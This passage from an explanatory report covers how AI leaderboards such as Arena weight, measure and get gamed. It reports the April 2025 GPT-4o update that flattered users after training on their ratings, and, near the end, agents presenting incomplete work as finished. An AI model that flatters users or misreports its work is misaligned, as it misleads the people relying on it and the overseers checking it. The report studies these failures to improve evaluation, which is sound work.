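Developers may also care little about risk for financial reasons. A large company can absorb a bad quarter on one scorecard, especially if several others rate the same model. A start-up that needs a good result to raise money has more to fear from a single random draw of the weights. Truong and colleagues' method works on both kinds of company, but only while they are uncertain about what the evaluator can test.

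### Publishing the rule first and the weights afterwards

Bevan and Hood suggest a compromise in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, in which assessments are "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". They compare this to a lottery, whose organisers can explain exactly how the draw works without helping anyone predict the numbers.

A scorecard's publisher could announce the possible sets of weights, the probability of each and a deadline for submitting systems. After the deadline, it would choose one set using a random number it doesn't control, such as the result of a national lottery on a date named in advance. Nobody would know the weights before the draw, so no employee could leak them. The publisher would then release the weights and every system's results so anyone could check the totals.

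Sealing the weights in an envelope gives weaker protection. A publisher that chooses the weights itself and leaves a sealed copy with an auditor cannot change them after seeing the results, but it can still tell a favoured developer what they are or choose weights that suit that developer.

Test questions need more secrecy than weights, because someone has to write them before the draw. Drawing 400 questions at random from a public pool offers little protection if developers can train on the whole pool. The publisher has to keep the pool private and let an independent auditor inspect it for errors and favouritism. After each round, the publisher could release the questions it used, but a scorecard with 400 questions a quarter would then need 1,600 new ones a year. Releasing only a sample would require fewer new questions and reveal less about what the evaluator tends to test, but outsiders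 would have to trust the auditor about the rest.

The compromise is harder to apply to the kinds of test, because a complete rule for the draw includes a list of everything the publisher might test. In the four-skill example, such a list would reduce society's result from 0.50 to 0.35. The publisher could instead announce broad categories and reserve a stated share of the score, such as a tenth, for tests that it reveals only afterwards. Developers would then know how much of the score depended on unannounced tests, but the publisher would have to find new kinds of test for every round.

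## Usage metrics: votes, engagement and market share

Users bring new questions to AI models every day, so a score based on their behaviour has some of the unpredictability that secret tests are meant to provide. The invented scorecard measured usage by counting weekly users. Publishers can also record which of two answers people prefer, how they rate a single answer, whether they come back, and how much traffic each model receives. These metrics cover real work that a laboratory test might miss, but anything else that attracts or pleases people also raises the score.

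### What each metric records

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Ri and Rj are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of votes. The formula can compare two models through shared opponents, even if they were never matched directly.

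Ratings, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, cover one model at a time. Retention, such as the share of users who return after a month, can reveal disappointments that appear only with time, but people also stay out of habit or because their employer chose the product. Traffic share reflects price and speed, which a vote between two free answers does not. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, measures traffic in tokens, or small pieces of text, so a model that uses three times as many tokens for the same job counts as having three times the traffic.

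Usage metrics can also include behaviour during a task. In June 2026 Arena began to rank AI agents on the average of their results for five signals: users' approval clicks, praise versus complaints, success after a correction, recovery from command-line errors, and calls to tools that do not exist. The site picks the model for each session at random, so the results, unlike market share, do not depend on which kinds of people prefer which model. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, from writing code to planning. In real sessions, some models with low list prices cost more in practice because they took more steps.

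A metric based on real work can still be badly designed. Arena's correction signal measured only whether an agent fixed mistakes that users pointed out. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could score 90 per cent, while one that made none earned no credit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new definition on 30 September 2026 that also rewards getting things right the first time.

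### How the prompts set the weights

A leaderboard based on votes weights each kind of task by its share of the prompts, so nobody has to specify a weight for coding or writing. If 20 per cent of prompts concern coding, coding has about 20 per cent of the weight, and that weight changes as the mix of prompts changes.

Suppose Model X wins 60 per cent of its votes against Model Y on coding prompts but 45 per cent on writing prompts. Which model leads overall then depends on the share of coding prompts.

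| Coding / writing prompts | X's share of votes | X's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 45 = 48% | −14 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 45 = 52.5% | +17 |

Model X overtakes model Y when coding reaches a third of the prompts, although neither model has changed. A publisher could fix the weights by scoring each category separately and combining the scores in constant proportions, but the total would then gradually stop reflecting what people currently ask.

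The mix of prompts on Arena has changed a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that English fell from over 80 per cent of prompts in 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. The mix also reflects the site's users, who are disproportionately software developers. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

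The operator influences the mix too. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. The new votes also introduced two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added corrections for both.

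Old votes cause a further problem when models leave the site. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. One model, for example, beat another 90 per cent of the time on the first kind but only 20 per cent on the second. The prompts shifted from the first kind to the second over the course of 2,000 battles. When one model left halfway through, the final ranking of the four changed, because its old results still affected the scores of models that were now being compared on different tasks. They counted 205 of Arena's 243 public models as effectively retired, although the official list named only 47.

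### Private variants and unequal data

Developers can test many versions of a model on Arena's voters, even though they cannot memorise prompts that have not yet been written. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 unnamed variants on Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten during the first three months of the year. Developers did not have to publish every variant's results, so they could release the one that scored best.

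Publishing only the best variant's score inflates it even if all the variants are identical. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck typically moves a score by about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

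Access to data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's battles, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30 per cent. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. Past prompts help a developer prepare because users repeat some of them. In January, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word.

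To estimate the value of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate against a Llama model, as judged by another language model, rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 42.7 per cent with the 30 per cent mixture and 49.9 per cent with the 70 per cent mixture. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5 per cent to 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively. Training on Arena data therefore improved the models' performance on Arena-style prompts without making them more knowledgeable. Some of that gain may still be useful to people who ask similar questions.

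### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several variants if there was capacity, and that large companies test more because they build more. It also pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, and that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. Given that overlap, readers should not have treated the gap between the scores as a difference in quality, though a developer still gains an advantage by choosing the higher-scoring copy.

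The main dispute was over how much private testing raises a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation for identical copies gives a similar figure, about 14 points for the best of 50 with 3,000 votes each.

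If the site pools new votes with those from private testing, the error due to luck shrinks only gradually. A score that is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes would still be about 5 points too high after another 3,000. Discarding the votes from private testing removes the error at once.

Even unlimited votes would not correct for a model built to please this audience. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version separately and promised to tighten its policy.

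Arena argues that it is good to help developers find the version people like best, which is true if voters' preferences match the goal. Willison objected that publishing only the chosen model's score still encourages companies to game the system and hides results that would help outsiders judge their work.

Both sides had a stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and the operator was defending its own product. They also agreed on some fixes. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. The site now also keeps a public list of retired models. Under its September 2025 rules, LMArena still favoured high-scoring models when choosing which ones to show. The April 2026 rules describe the choice as typically uniform, with exceptions for new and leading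 models.

The researchers had also asked Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every result permanently. The April 2026 rules include neither change. Arena still lets developers test multiple variants, shares the results with them privately and lists only publicly available models.

### Entering the same model twice

Even if every result were published, a developer could still release several near-identical models. Under mean win rates, copies help the developer by changing the field of rivals. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that they also help under Bradley–Terry scoring, because each copy gets its own random draw of votes. If ten equally good models compete, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model instead of one, the chance that one of them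 comes first is 5/14, or 36 per cent.

More votes reduce this advantage, but the leading models have similar scores. At the time of the study, the top model on Arena beat the 20th in only 58 per cent of votes, a lead of about 56 points. The researchers simulated new votes, treating the site's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. In specialised rankings with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, such as coding and expert questions, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Models at the very top or bottom gained almost nothing.

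The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own models in advance. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest estimated score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model score 1,060 and 1,040. If the developer ranked the first copy higher, the scores stand. If it ranked the second copy higher, both get 1,040. Since the copies are identical, the developer can only guess which will score higher, so its best score averages 1,050, the same as for a single entry. The site doesn't need to detect which models are copies.

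In the simulations, this removed nearly all the benefit of copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless developers ranked their own models very badly. But a developer might have reason to lie about its order if its best model is closed and its second-best is downloadable. An unlucky score for the closed model could keep the second one out of first place among downloadable models, so the developer would rank the downloadable one first. Hays and colleagues propose applying the correction separately within each category's ranking, such as the one for downloadable models. Another variant ignores the developer's order once there are enough votes to tell the models apart.

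The method also assumes that developers enter all their models together. On a live site, a developer could add copies one at a time, wait for one to get a lucky score and then rank that copy first. A less ambitious defence is to tell readers how uncertain the order is. Arena now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly have beside its current rank.

### Closer scores, different strengths

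If users chose models only by overall score, they might all use the same one. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026 and in OpenRouter's traffic from January 2025 (*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*). The Arena data covered 422 models from 59 organisations.

Developers tended to repair their weaknesses. For every 10 points further a developer was behind the best rival in a category, its next models improved by an additional 4.8 points in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66 per cent.

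The models still had different strengths, however. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 developer-category combinations stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, remained relatively strong in creative writing. Because overall gaps are smaller and these differences persist, the ranking depends more on what people ask. For Models X and Y, the change in prompts shifted their relative scores by 31 points, more than half the gap between Arena's first and 20th models in early 2026.

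Traffic became more dispersed as the leading models drew closer together. The researchers measured this with the effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Three models with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent count as 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 equal competitors. In the 19 months to August 2026, the effective number of models on OpenRouter rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70 per cent of the tokens.

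Votes and traffic therefore broadly agree, which is some evidence that Arena scores reflect what customers want. But the scores may also influence which models customers choose. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks the model automatically. Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused either trend.

### When user ratings made ChatGPT flattering

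In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's measurements contributed to this behavior.

OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that combined several weighted signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It presented this as an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

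The checks before release failed in a similar way. Standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later, after monitoring early use and feedback. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, according to an excerpt in a post of the same title on its user forum (2025).

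This was one company's internal training reward, not a public scorecard. A reward changes a model directly over many rounds of training, whereas a scorecard influences models through the decisions of developers and their customers. But the arithmetic of adding a metric is the same for both. Suppose a scorecard weights capability and safety at 0.5 each, and its publisher adds user approval at 0.2. If the other two weights shrink in proportion, each falls to 0.4.

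Suppose a developer can make its model more agreeable in a way that raises approval by three standard deviations and lowers safety by one. This change would have lowered the model's score by 0.5 points under the old weights, but it raises the score by 3 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 points under the new ones. This happens even though safety still has twice the weight of approval and nobody decided that it mattered less. If the publisher had guaranteed safety a minimum weight of 0.5, it would have had to take all of approval's weight from capability, and the change would have raised the score by only 0.1 points.

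### How much weight usage should have

The argument for giving usage metrics a high weight is that users know what they need. Haupt and colleagues audited benchmark questions and found that few matched the work people most want AI to do, while usage data come from that work. Users also notice faults that a publisher forgot to test for. Even in the GPT-4o case, a few days of wider use helped reveal a problem that the company's standard tests had missed.

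The argument for a cap is that users reward only what they notice and care about. A voter may prefer a confident answer without checking whether it is true. Someone who gets help with a fraud may rate the model highly, but the victim doesn't get to vote. Usage metrics also weight prompts by frequency rather than importance, so if one prompt in a thousand concerns a medical emergency, such prompts get only a thousandth of the weight.

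The cap should be lower the more approval developers can gain for a given loss elsewhere. In the three-metric example, with the remaining weight split equally between capability and safety, approval would need a weight below 1/7 (14 per cent) for the agreeable change to lower the overall score. If the same loss of safety raised approval by only one standard deviation, any weight below a third would be enough. A strict cap also reduces the reward for improvements that only users can see, such as clearer explanations.

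To limit the influence of votes, Arena has built a ranking that combines them with labels for whether the claims in each answer are true. The labels get 25 per cent of the weight by default. A large enough lead in votes can still make up for false claims, so an inaccurate model could come first, although Arena considers this essentially impossible. The ranking also has limited reach, since Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes it as a setting that readers must select.

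A cap on usage's weight does not limit how many points usage can add. In the invented scorecard with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and a fixed scale, suppose System A gains 100 million users because its developer bundles it with a popular product. Its usage result rises by five standard deviations, which at a weight of 0.2 raises its total by 1.0, from 0.15 to 1.15. It overtakes System B, which has 0.80, without any improvement in capability or safety. If the publisher also limits each usage result to two standard deviations above the average, A's total rises only to 0.35.

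Usage data can also support a safety metric, so a cap on the weight of all such data would be too broad. Arena noticed in its study of agent sessions that agents occasionally presented incomplete work as finished. A user who believed the agent might click the approval button. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to measure unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. A publisher could cap the weight of approval and popularity, and count such failures under safety.
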